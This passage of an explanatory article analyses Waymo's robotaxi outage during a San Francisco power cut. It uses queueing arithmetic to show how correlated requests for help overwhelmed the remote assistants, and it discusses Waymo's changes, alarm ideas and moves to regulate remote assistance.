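The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, nearly five hours after the outage began. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That is a fair description of what happened at the dark junctions, but engineers also chose to let a car wait in a traffic lane for an answer. Smith's objection to pausing in a live lane applies to that choice regardless of how many people are on duty.

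Lost connections may have contributed, because the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Smith suggested this before Waymo published its explanation. He also suggested that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have sorted its queue of requests badly. In pictures of the scene, he noticed some robotaxis blocking others, which would have required staff to free the cars in the right order. Waymo blames only the backlog and has not published data that would rule out the other explanations.

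### When every car calls at once

A company can share a small staff among many cars if the cars need help at different times. In February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). Suppose, with an invented figure, that each car has a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment. On average 30 cars then need help. If the cars are independent, the number typically varies by

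√(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 5.4,

so 70 assistants are more than seven standard deviations above the average and would practically never all be busy.

That margin disappears if the cars' needs are even slightly linked. With N cars, a chance p and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation is

√(N p (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) ρ)).

A correlation of just 0.01 between cars' requests for help raises the standard deviation of the number needing help at once from 5.4 to 30. A staff of 70 assistants is then only 1.3 standard deviations above the average demand. A power cut links the cars far more strongly, because they all meet dark traffic lights in the same hour. An operator who sized the staff using data from ordinary months would have no warning of this.

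Whether the assistants can keep up depends on how often each car asks for help. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 30 assistants, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On a normal day each car asks once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute, and the assistants keep up easily. In a power cut each moving car asks every 20 minutes. That makes 50 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 30, so the queue grows.

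The queue stops growing only because waiting cars make no new requests. It settles when 600 cars are still moving, because they make 600 / 20 = 30 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can handle. The other 400 cars stand still, 370 of them waiting for an assistant, and a typical wait is about 12 minutes. If the jams then make each request take two minutes, the assistants can handle only 15 a minute, and 700 cars stand still. A threefold rise in requests per car has then immobilised most of the fleet, although every car can cross a dark junction once it gets its answer.

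Operators can reduce delays by having cars ask for help less often. If each car in this example asked every 40 minutes, the fleet would make 25 requests a minute, and the original 30 assistants could answer them with little delay. Waymo's main change takes this approach. It sent its fleet an update that gives cars information about a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also says that it has improved its staffing for large incidents, trained its hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency.

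However, fewer checks mean that the cars make more decisions without a person, and Waymo introduced the checks for safety. It has not published how often an assistant's answer differed from the car's own plan. If the two almost always agreed, dropping the checks adds little risk. But if the assistants corrected one crossing in a hundred, 7,000 unchecked crossings would include about 70 mistakes.

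The request rate could also serve as an alarm. A jump from 17 to 50 requests a minute is obvious within minutes, before most of the fleet has stopped. The alarm needs no labels or knowledge of the cause. An operator could respond by taking no new passengers and telling cars to park while they can still reach the kerb. Waymo did this only late in the afternoon. The cars have to be able to park without help, and the message has to reach them over a network that may be failing.

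Adding people helps less if they can only give advice. Waymo's remote assistants do not steer the cars. Only a response team in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The city's fire department says that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car at all, so firefighters have to move it.

Outsiders lack the numbers to check whether any company now has enough staff. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven operators of self-driving vehicles in February 2026, and none disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The delay on the link between car and remote staff varied, and the Office of Senator Markey (2026) concludes that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.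 At the March hearing, Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

The same limit applies to people who back up other models. A shop that screens 2,000 orders an hour and sends 1% of them to reviewers needs enough staff to review 20 an hour. If a new kind of order lowers the model's confidence and the share sent to reviewers rises to 20%, they receive 400 an hour, and the shop has to delay the excess orders, approve them unchecked or refuse them. When sepsis alerts rose in the hospitals in spring 2020, they likewise went to nurses who were already short of time.

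Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance. A 2024 California law partly does this by requiring that, from July 2026, emergency workers who call an operator of driverless cars reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher had waited 53 minutes. The fire and emergency departments also asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, which would keep cars away without a call, but the company would not commit to this at the March hearing.
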